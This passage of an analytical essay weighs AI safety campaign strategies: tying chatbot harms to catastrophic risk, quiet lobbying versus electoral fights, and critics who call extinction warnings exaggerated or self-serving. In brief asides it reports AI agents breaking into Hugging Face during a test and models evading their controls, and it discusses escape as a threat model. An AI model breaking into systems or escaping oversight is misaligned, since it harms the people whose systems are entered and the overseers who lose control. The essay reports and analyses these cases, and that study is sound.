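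But the surveys show only that grievance and worry about AI are common among the same kinds of people, and either could exist without the other. Trippenbach and colleagues also identify two groups as especially easy to mobilise, and neither seems to be losing out under the system. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are highly educated, use AI eagerly and fear for their white-collar jobs. "World Guardians" are relatively affluent, feel fairly secure in their jobs, and worry about society and future generations. The second group suggests that some people will act on a danger that doesn't threaten them personally.

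Worry about jobs doesn't easily lead to political action either. People in the focus groups cared deeply about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### From chatbots to catastrophe

A campaign about present harms would do little for people who fear extinction unless it also reduced catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues propose a second step to connect the two. Pressure from parents, workers and others adds up to what they call "policy demand", and officials respond with laws that go beyond the original complaint. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They think concern about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to rules on safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules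 and institutions against catastrophic risks.

Suppose parents campaign after a teenager's death and win mandatory testing, audits, liability and whistleblower protection. The company must now test how its chatbot responds to a distressed 14-year-old. That test would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus or break into other computers, and a rule about products on sale would not cover a model that the company used only internally. The auditors would know about child psychology and age checks, but their legal right to inspect an AI company could later be useful to inspectors with other expertise. Liability would give the company less reason to prevent a disaster that left nobody alive to sue or caused more damage than it could pay for. Whistleblower protection would be the most useful of the four against other AI risks, because an engineer who saw a model evading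 its controls could report it, provided the law covered more than dangers to children.

None of these rules would limit how capable AI becomes or bind companies in other countries, so MIRI would gain very little from them. People with more faith in testing could gain a lot, but only if someone changed what the tests measured.

Actual proposals have often been narrower than the four-part list. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have introduced a bill to ban AI companion chatbots for minors, which could pass and work without reducing any catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger and name age restrictions as one of the "shallow interventions" at which a campaign might stall.

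*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Attention moved from bad content to the design of the platforms, and the Act that followed imposed broad duties on them. Ministers and the regulator have kept adding to it, and the government extended it to AI chatbots after people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make fake intimate images. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament refused. The essay credits this to public support for child safety, and argues that an organised public matters most after a law passes, when companies try to weaken it.

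The precedent shows that a law can expand, but this one has expanded mostly to cover other online harms. Moving from harmful posts to harmful chatbots is a much shorter step than moving from chatbots to loss of control. In 2025 California legislated on both chatbots and catastrophic risks: it passed SB 243, the first US state law on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which makes leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But SB 53 came a year after the veto of SB 1047, whose supporters had worried about catastrophe from the start, so it is at least as much a success for people who raised the subject directly as for those who started with visible harms. The essay concedes that the wider effect is unproven.

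### Objections to recruiting people this way

Critics can call the strategy a bait and switch. A mother signs a petition to make chatbots safe for her children, then learns that the organisers wanted her support for a campaign to stop the training of powerful models. She might well feel used, even if she came to agree with them. Opponents would want to tell her, and they could easily find the evidence because Trippenbach and colleagues have published the plan.

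The reply is that campaigners can care about both dangers and explain openly how they are connected. According to the essay, a parent who learns why companies cannot make a companion chatbot reliably safe may begin to see what that means for other AI systems. This explanation works well for chatbots because developers' inability to fully control their models contributes to both problems. It works less well for jobs, because an AI system that replaces an accountant is doing what its makers intended, which gives nobody a reason to expect that AI will escape control.

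A fair test is whether supporters would still sign if they knew how the organisers meant to use their names. Organisers can find out by telling them, though they would lose some signatures. Vivid stories can also mislead people before any switch takes place. Trippenbach and colleagues note that stories such as Adam Raine's make people think such deaths are more common than they may be, yet they recommend telling these stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign could give the best available figures alongside the story.

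Another worry is that an angry public will demand the wrong remedies. It may want a ban that deprives people of useful tools, or accept a warning label and stop pressing for more. Even the Online Safety Act has age checks that people can dodge with a virtual private network, and Wikipedia took the government to court over the Act. The essay proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore and that experts write the rules. This should produce better laws, but it makes the first objection harder to answer, because the more the experts' rules differ from what the public asked for, the more the public seems to have been there only to supply pressure.

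The strategy also depends on allies with other aims. The essay points to the local groups fighting data centres and argues that allies can be useful without sharing one's beliefs. But many of these groups object to water use, noise and electricity bills, and a company could satisfy them by building somewhere else. One commenter on the essay, who thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown", would join a movement about plainly visible harms but not one devoted solely to extinction. MIRI's approach would lose this person, and a movement that started with visible harms might lose them too if it later turned to extinction. Campaigners could keep such allies by limiting joint demands to measures that each side wants for its own reasons, such as incident reporting, and arguing for anything more drastic under their own name. They can still talk about extinction in the meantime, because *Anthropomorphism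 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about it did not reduce people's concern about present harms.

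## Whether to keep AI out of party politics or fight elections on it

Campaigners who agree on a message can still disagree about its audience. Some would approach only officials and experts, because a mass campaign could lead one party to commit itself against safety measures and block them for years. Even the minority party can do this in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. Others reply that voters have no say over AI until politicians disagree about it in public, and that AI companies will get their way in the meantime.

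### Persuading officials quietly

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the case for concentrating on officials and experts. The argument has four main premises:

1. Reducing the risk will take cooperation from both parties.
2. A campaign aimed at the public is likely to split it into camps for and against AI safety, perhaps along party lines.
3. Most people will not care about a remote and strange danger until it does severe harm, which may be too late.
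4. Officials sometimes act on dangers that voters ignore, and persuading them is quicker than persuading the public.

The post also describes a less obvious harm from a split. Once one party adopts the cause, it will make AI policy to fit its ideology and neglect concerns that don't fit. For instance, a party that trusts regulators might give a new AI agency sweeping powers and dismiss the worry that a later government could abuse them.

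The post supports its fourth premise with the examples of biological weapons and asteroids, which officials have dealt with quietly and without popular demand. Asteroids are a weak example because nobody makes money from them. Export controls, which the post also cites, are a better one because they went ahead even though they cost chipmakers sales. The post is tentative and concedes two points against its argument. Climate activists built a popular movement around a danger that lay mostly in the future, which counts against the third premise. AI safety had also already become politicised, although its supporters had done little to publicise it.

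In a June 2021 article for the newsletter Slow Boring, Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued that Congress passes laws with votes from both parties because the public isn't paying attention. They called this "Secret Congress." In late 2020, for example, Congress put $35 billion into clean energy research and restricted hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Hardly anyone called this a climate bill, and it passed while the far more famous Green New Deal did not.

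Bazelon and Yglesias explain this by what politicians stand to gain. When a well-known bill passes with both parties' votes, the president looks successful, which hurts the other party at the next election. Its members therefore have a reason to oppose even a bill they like, and their primary voters may punish them for not opposing it. An obscure bill doesn't give either side a political victory. Bazelon and Yglesias cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that Congress divides more sharply over a proposal when the president champions it. They advise advocates to brief congressional staff and find sponsors in both parties, and not to bother with hashtags or mass-membership groups.

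Suppose each party has 50 senators, and a bill to require safety tests needs 60 votes. While the bill gets little public attention, 35 senators from one party and 27 from the other support it, so it would pass with 62. The first party then campaigns loudly for the bill. Now 48 of its senators support it but only 9 from the other party do, so it fails with 57. But the original 62 votes would have counted only if the Senate's leaders had scheduled a vote, and they have little reason to do that for an obscure bill.

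Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* objects that bills may get little coverage because hardly anyone opposes them and there is no fight to report, rather than the other way around. Keeping quiet about a controversial bill would not make it uncontroversial. The 2021 infrastructure law passed the Senate with votes from both parties despite getting plenty of attention. Bazelon and Yglesias also list bills that passed with little attention without counting those that failed with equally little attention, so their examples can't show how much obscurity improves a bill's chances. Lee's finding is better evidence, but it concerns the president's involvement rather than publicity in general. It suggests that advocates should worry more about a president taking sides, as Trump has on AI, than about news coverage.

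In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects voters' anger about AI to follow the economy and the news, and to be only loosely connected to what AI is doing. If unemployment rises for some other reason, people will blame AI anyway, and politicians will tie AI to causes they already supported. A programme to support displaced workers can still work under these conditions, because it only has to be roughly right, and it could never pass without public pressure. But Leicht thinks a roughly right rule for the most advanced systems could be worse than none. For example, it might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public would have less control over them.

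Leicht's cautionary example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. According to the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, the bill would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed further AI legislation. Leicht considers it so incoherent that even sympathisers defend it only as a way to "send a message".

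### Bringing the voters in

The opposite view owes a lot to the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whose *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins it. When a third person steps into a fight between two others, the balance changes whatever the newcomer does. People who are winning a private fight therefore try to keep it private, because they know the result in advance if they can keep the fight small enough. People who are losing appeal to the government or the public.

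Imagine that an AI company and three of its researchers disagree about whether a new model needs outside testing. The company pays the researchers' salaries and knows the relevant officials, so it will win as long as nobody else hears about it. If one researcher tells a newspaper about the disagreement, and a candidate for Congress promises to make testing mandatory, the company has to persuade voters too.

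Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and said that no such view could be proved. His view doesn't imply that the losing side always gains from a bigger fight, because newcomers bring their own aims. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes on his 1960 book *The Semisovereign People*, mentions the growth of the Democratic Party after 1932, which set its old organisations against its new members. According to the notes, he still preferred elections to lobbying because interest groups mostly represent the well-off, and the people are "powerless if the political enterprise is not competitive".

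The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly conclude, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), that AI has become an issue "that voters must decide on". They note that most voters want AI regulation. In one survey of likely voters in May 2025, more than 70% wanted state and federal regulators to have a role. Yet in December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Sanders and Schneier see an opening for candidates of either party to campaign against the harm AI does.

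The argument for fighting elections on AI has three premises. AI companies have more money and better access than their critics, so they win when only insiders take part. Most voters side with the critics, so involving them would change the result. Voters can act on their views only if candidates offer them a choice.

Some campaigners also argue that no worthwhile AI law can pass quietly. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the best law available under present political limits to a spiderweb in the path of a Boeing 747. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result.

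AI safety advocates have faced partisan suspicion even while staying out of public view. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that funded much early research on AI safety. The AI publication Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Transformer partly blames the advocates' secrecy for this suspicion.

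### Who wins when nobody is watching

A 2025 fight over state AI laws shows both kinds of politics. Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban in a budget bill, and a New York state senator complained in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees* (2025) that they had "tucked" it in at the last minute. The ban would have been hard to sell to the public as a separate bill, so obscurity helped the industry, as Schattschneider would have predicted.

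The ban then drew public attention. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written that September, credits popular opposition with killing the ban. Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn voiced that opposition in Washington, and 99 senators voted to strike the ban from the bill. In this case, public attention brought the parties together rather than dividing them, which counts against a simple reading of the Secret Congress thesis.

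Leicht draws a narrower lesson, that attention is useful for blocking proposals. The ban's opponents, who included Nashville artists and people who feared extinction, only had to agree that they disliked it. They did not agree on what Congress should do instead. Blackburn later wrote a 291-page draft law, with the elimination of "Regulatory Interstate Chaos" among the aims in its full title, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted to stop data centres.

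This is a fair description of what happened in Washington, but stopping a bad law can also make room for a better one. Later in 2025, California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risks, which the ban would have hindered.

The industry's supporters lost the vote, then got part of what they wanted from Trump's December order, which needed no vote. By July 2026, Congress also had a proposal for a Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Insiders could easily agree to trade state laws for a federal framework, and voters who rely on those laws might not find out until it was too late.

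Officials sometimes change their minds without an election. Bullock describes how the Trump administration dismissed the national security risks of AI for months, then changed its approach after Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026. That supports the case for quiet persuasion, although the evidence that persuaded officials came from a new model, not a lobbyist. Five months after the announcement, however, Trump was calling AI risks a hoax.

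Policies won quietly are easy to reverse because few people outside government know about them or have a reason to defend them. Alys Key (2025), in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, lists several successes of the "inside game", including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act. By contrast, public support for child safety probably helped Britain's Online Safety Act survive the petition against it. But publicity can also put a law at risk, because a new government may be more eager to repeal one that its voters associate with the other side.

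### Allies on the left and the right

An issue can be prominent without dividing the parties if each party contains people on both sides. The political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026) argues in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* that AI currently splits the elites within each party. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are hostile to the AI industry, while other Democrats, such as the investor Reid Hoffman, support it. Among Republicans, Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley oppose the industry, while Vice President JD Vance and the investor Marc Andreessen champion it.

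The two groups of critics met in Washington on 15 September 2026, at a "Pro-Human Assembly" organised by the Future of Life Institute. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bernie Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke after him and said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

Sanders and Bannon agreed about who was to blame but wanted different remedies. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause the development of advanced AI, whereas Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders looks to Congress, while Bannon would rather have Trump use executive power because legislation would take too long. Cutting China off from American technology could make it less willing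 to sign the treaty that Sanders wants.

Schattschneider's later work, *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960), explains why such alliances are hard to keep together. He argued that a new conflict turns former enemies into allies and former allies into enemies, so it can dominate politics only if people play down the old one. Bannon has done some of this, setting aside disagreements over immigration because he considers AI the "defining issue" of the future, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*.

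Many activists won't make that trade. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) condemned the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, and called this an alliance with the "fascist right". The site belongs to a small Trotskyist party, but plenty of ordinary Democrats dislike Bannon as much as it does. An opponent could break up the alliance just by reminding each side who the other side is.

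Saunders doubts that the alliance is deep. The left-wing and right-wing critics sound alike, but the officials among them have pursued different policies. As head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, Lina Khan fought mergers, while Hawley has focused on social media companies' legal immunity and on banning TikTok. The split within each party is also among politicians, donors and policy experts, and most voters still rank AI well below inflation or healthcare.

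It may not last, either. Some political scientists think voters adopt their party leaders' positions, while Saunders thinks voters often join the party whose leaders already agree with them. Under either theory, Republican and Democratic voters would divide over AI if their leaders settled on opposite sides. The critics within each party can prevent this only if they keep enough influence to stop their leaders from settling on a position, and Saunders notes that in 2026 the industry's Republican supporters had the vice presidency and most of the say over federal AI policy.

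Some AI bills have avoided partisan division. In January 2026, when fake intimate images made with the chatbot Grok were in the news, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who create such images. The issue was prominent, and no senator wanted to oppose the bill. But as the magazine Reason points out, the bill doesn't make AI companies liable for what their users do. A separate bill from Dick Durbin, who also sponsored the DEFIANCE Act, would do that, and the companies have much more reason to fight it. Unanimity on deepfakes is therefore weak evidence that the parties would agree on rules that cost the industry money.

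### Well-funded lobbies and hostile parties

Advocates of quiet persuasion have to explain why well-funded lobbies wouldn't beat them at it. The industry has far better access to officials, as the count of European Commission meetings showed. Leicht replies that the contest is less lopsided than the old fights against tobacco companies, because AI safety now has wealthy donors, good policy ideas and allies in Washington. Leicht also argues that companies have a reason to bargain in private, because they know the public is turning against them and that refusing a sensible compromise now may lead to a much harsher law later.

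The second reply is more interesting, but it relies on anger that quiet persuaders don't want to stir up. If every campaigner took Leicht's advice, the companies would have less to fear. Leicht could answer that the threat doesn't depend on campaigners, because AI will become a major issue whatever they do. Even so, companies may prefer to spend their money on preventing the harsher law. In August 2025 industry backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend without limit on elections), with more than $100 million.

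Leicht also admits that the democratic objection troubles him, since the plan deliberately delays the public's say. His answer is that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems and can judge the results at the next election. This is reasonable for an ordinary policy that a later government can correct. It is less reassuring if AI development might do something irreversible before then, as many of the people Leicht is advising believe.

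Leicht makes a different argument against mass campaigns, to which these objections don't apply. He thinks the opposition to the ban on state laws impressed senators because it looked spontaneous. If AI safety groups had paid to organise it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, a fake grassroots movement. In a later comment, Leicht clarified that he objects to manufacturing a movement, not to people organising themselves. That distinction is hard to apply, because almost every successful movement has had paid organisers. But his argument gives campaigners a good reason to be open about their funding and to help existing groups of parents, artists or workers instead of inventing new ones.

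Those who want to fight elections on AI have to explain why this wouldn't turn one party against AI safety. Some say the parties will divide anyway. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a campaigner, describes a split between left and right as worrying but almost inevitable. Even if that is true, the timing matters, because a law passed before the split may create an agency, a testing regime or habits within companies that a hostile government would find hard to undo. Climate change is the obvious warning, since it became a party issue in the United States after years of more general concern.

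A better reply is that campaigners can compete in both parties. They could back candidates who support safety laws in both Republican and Democratic primaries, so that it would be risky for either party's leaders to treat the cause as belonging to the other side. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that organises protests for a halt to AI development, told Key that the group must avoid climate-style polarisation "at all costs" and welcomes anyone who supports its proposals. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht describes a related pressure on members of Congress, none of whom wants a vote against child safety on the record in an election year, especially with a PAC ready to advertise it.

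For this to work, campaigners have to support a Republican with a good record on AI against a Democrat with a bad one, even if they detest the Republican's other views, and many won't. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* predicts that activists will bring their other causes with them, and the campaigner who fears a left-right split also has "zero interest" in pretending to be conservative. That refusal is honest, but a movement made up mostly of such people will look like part of the left, whatever it says in its leaflets.

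The choice between the two strategies also depends on how much campaigners want. A rule that companies must report accidents might pass as a few paragraphs in a larger bill. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants could not, because every AI company and its investors would notice. Leicht thinks a popular movement for a pause would fail and that diplomats make more progress on AI in private. Diplomats could negotiate a treaty in private, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so supporters of a halt would eventually need votes from both parties on a highly visible issue.

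## The case that the alarm is exaggerated, self-serving or a distraction

Critics say that warnings of extinction overstate the danger, serve the people who give them, and draw attention away from present harms. Many critics make two of these claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the fears absurd and says constant attention to them has made matters worse. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards the extinction story as a diversion spread by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

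The three claims need separate answers, because any of them could be true without the others. An honest researcher with nothing to gain could overestimate the danger, and a company could profit from an accurate warning. But the charge of distraction depends partly on the charge of exaggeration, because few people would call the warnings a distraction if extinction from AI were likely.

### AI as a normal technology

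The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that the alarm is exaggerated. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that superintelligence, as usually described, is an incoherent idea. They present this as a worldview and don't assign probabilities to it.

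Much of the argument is about speed. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, some people adopt the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. The last step is by far the slowest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) recalled that factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work. They took 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to reorganise their buildings and workforce around the assembly line. If AI takes a similar course, people will have decades to notice problems and correct them.

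Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at most tasks. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes their view that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limitations are so severe that a machine can far outperform people. The blog suggests this is because data contain only so much information. An AI system might therefore forecast elections slightly better than the best human forecaster, but making it more intelligent would hardly improve its forecasts.

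By 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks the main obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. A new drug needs clinical trials, which often last 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer is. His team also found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate might do the same 70% of its tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. Few firms would let an unpredictable agent run their accounts.

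Part of this argument is already out of date. Narayanan said in July 2026 that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great feats of scientific creativity, and within five months AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He could reply that anyone can check a proof, and that AI remains weaker at work whose success is hard to verify. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts. But two cases are a tiny sample, and the field is moving fast. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with colleagues in their newsletter, had acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

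A bigger difficulty is that slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can do harm without slowly reorganising a business. An AI system that escapes its controls inside the company that built it can also do harm without being widely adopted. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names two other incidents from May and June 2026.

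Unreliable agents can still be dangerous because an attacker may need only one success, while an employer needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time. An agent with a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each try has a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts.

### The cost of drastic remedies

Kapoor and Narayanan object most to the government interventions that the warnings are used to justify. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their software, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help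 protect against attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

They argue that trying to stop dangerous models from spreading would gain a few months at most, since competitors soon catch up. They add that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. They also point to the earlier alarm over encryption software. The US government restricted its export for fear that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

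MIRI disagrees about the bottleneck, since its proposed "off-switch" would work by controlling computing power. Resilience also requires survivors, so it can help a hospital restore its records after a cyberattack but can't help anyone recover from extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan's policy is therefore better if AI causes the kinds of damage earlier technologies did, but it would fail badly if AI could suddenly escape its makers' control. The incidents of 2026 make such an escape harder to dismiss, though an agent that breaks into a website is still far from one that could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

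Someone can accept these arguments and still want the public to worry about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done too little about resilience. In an interview reported in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Narayanan said technology had generally turned out well only because "a lot of people" worried about what could go wrong and governments regulated in time. He presumably wants the public to worry about different things from those MIRI emphasises.

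### Danger as a sales pitch

When a company's leaders say their product might end the world, they are also telling customers that it is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this point about extinction warnings in general, and others make it about Anthropic. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports a specialist's opinion that the company's dire warnings are hype, and notes that Anthropic presents itself as more responsible than OpenAI and xAI. Benthall finds the timing suspicious because extinction returned to the news in September 2026, just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

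The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further, describing the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself imposed. The industry has certainly made the story better known, but the history doesn't fit Ball's description well. The Future of Life Institute published its first open letter in January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI existed and six years before Anthropic did. Yudkowsky's warnings are older still, and MIRI has no AI product to sell. Benthall acknowledges that such fears are old and helped to motivate the founders of several AI labs.

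Calling a product dangerous is also a risky way to advertise it, because a government may believe the claim and restrict the product. In 2026 the United States had export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and according to Crilly's newspaper, the *Washington Examiner*, it lifted them after the company added safeguards. A company that only wanted to impress buyers could promote what its models can do without warning that AI might kill everyone. Still, a warning can be both sincere and good for business, and an executive who believes it may not notice how much it helps the company.

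### Sacks's charge of a political ploy

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has made a more political version of the charge. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". The argument for suspecting a ploy of this kind has four steps:

1. Strict rules cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they protect large companies from competition.
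2. A frightened public makes strict rules easier to pass.
3. The warnings come largely from the big AI companies, their current and former staff, and groups that depend on donors with a stake in AI.
4. The alarm is therefore a way to get those rules, and officials should disregard it.

The economic argument is sound, because a fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. A licence that costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry's established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

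The claim about money is also partly true, and people other than Trump's allies have noticed it. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose 2023 pause letter Musk signed. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained to Reuters that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI".

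The companies' lobbying record is mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the developers of the most powerful models, a rule that could shut out rivals. But OpenAI also lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the Californian safety bill. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network against strict regulation. If OpenAI's leaders wanted public fear to produce tough laws, much of this lobbying undermined that aim. More plausibly, they like regulation in general but dislike most of the specific bills.

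Anthropic fits Sacks's theory better because it has supported laws, including SB 53 in 2025. But SB 53 puts its duties on leading developers, so it is poorly suited to burdening small competitors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (May 2026) that slowing AI down would likely be good if it could be done "elegantly", and that without a coordinated global slowdown, development would continue at breakneck speed. A cynic could point out that this commits Anthropic to nothing until everyone else agrees, but an executive who really wanted to slow down and feared being overtaken would say the same thing.

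Elsewhere in the newsletter, Clark describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI progress. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, two newer companies that would be hurt by a scheme to protect established ones. A slowdown could also reduce the value of the employees' own shares. MIRI's proposal is even harder to explain as regulatory capture, because a worldwide halt would stop the companies that are supposed to benefit.

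### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if every large AI company were lobbying for rules to crush its rivals, that would not show that AI is safe. Someone who sells flood insurance has a reason to tell homeowners that the river will rise, so they should be wary of the seller but still check the river themselves.

Self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. An independent expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it is serious and 20% of the time if it is not, so the listener should raise the estimate to 50% after hearing that expert's warning. A company that profits from fear might issue a warning 90% of the time in either case, so its warning should leave the estimate at 20%.

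The final step of the argument goes too far. Officials may have good reason to disregard what an AI company's executives say about extinction. But they would still have to consider evidence that outsiders can check, and evidence from people who lose by giving it, such as Coxon, who gave up Anthropic shares. They should also be equally skeptical of people who play down the risk, because investors in AI, including Sacks, stand to gain if governments leave the industry alone.

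The suggestion that someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation is a factual claim that needs evidence, such as messages or payments. Marcus is a useful witness because he rejects Coxon's forecast and has no reason to protect it. He saw false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. He valued Coxon's post because it showed the public what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. Even if professional publicists had planned the whole announcement, that wouldn't change what those people believe.

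### The charge of distraction

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". Days later, the four researchers who wrote that paper responded with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the harm companies were already doing through the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a leading moral priority, for making speculative risks seem more important than present suffering.

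Gebru and her colleagues also argue that stories about AI systems that think and scheme lead people to blame the software, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They say such stories also exaggerate what the software can do, which encourages people to trust it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and immigrants subject to automated border controls.

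The point about responsibility is good, but it applies to only some extinction warnings. The pause letter's demands, such as audits and liability for harm, would hold the builders responsible. Gebru and colleagues agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that the hype overshadowed them. They were more convincing when they rejected the idea that society must simply "adapt" to whatever AI companies build. MIRI also rejects that idea, because it thinks governments could stop the companies altogether.

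Other critics argued that the alarm is a distraction. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The worry is reasonable because attention is limited, but a new reason to fear a technology might also make people take its other dangers more seriously.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

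The best test of how these warnings affect readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology.

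In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms to society, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

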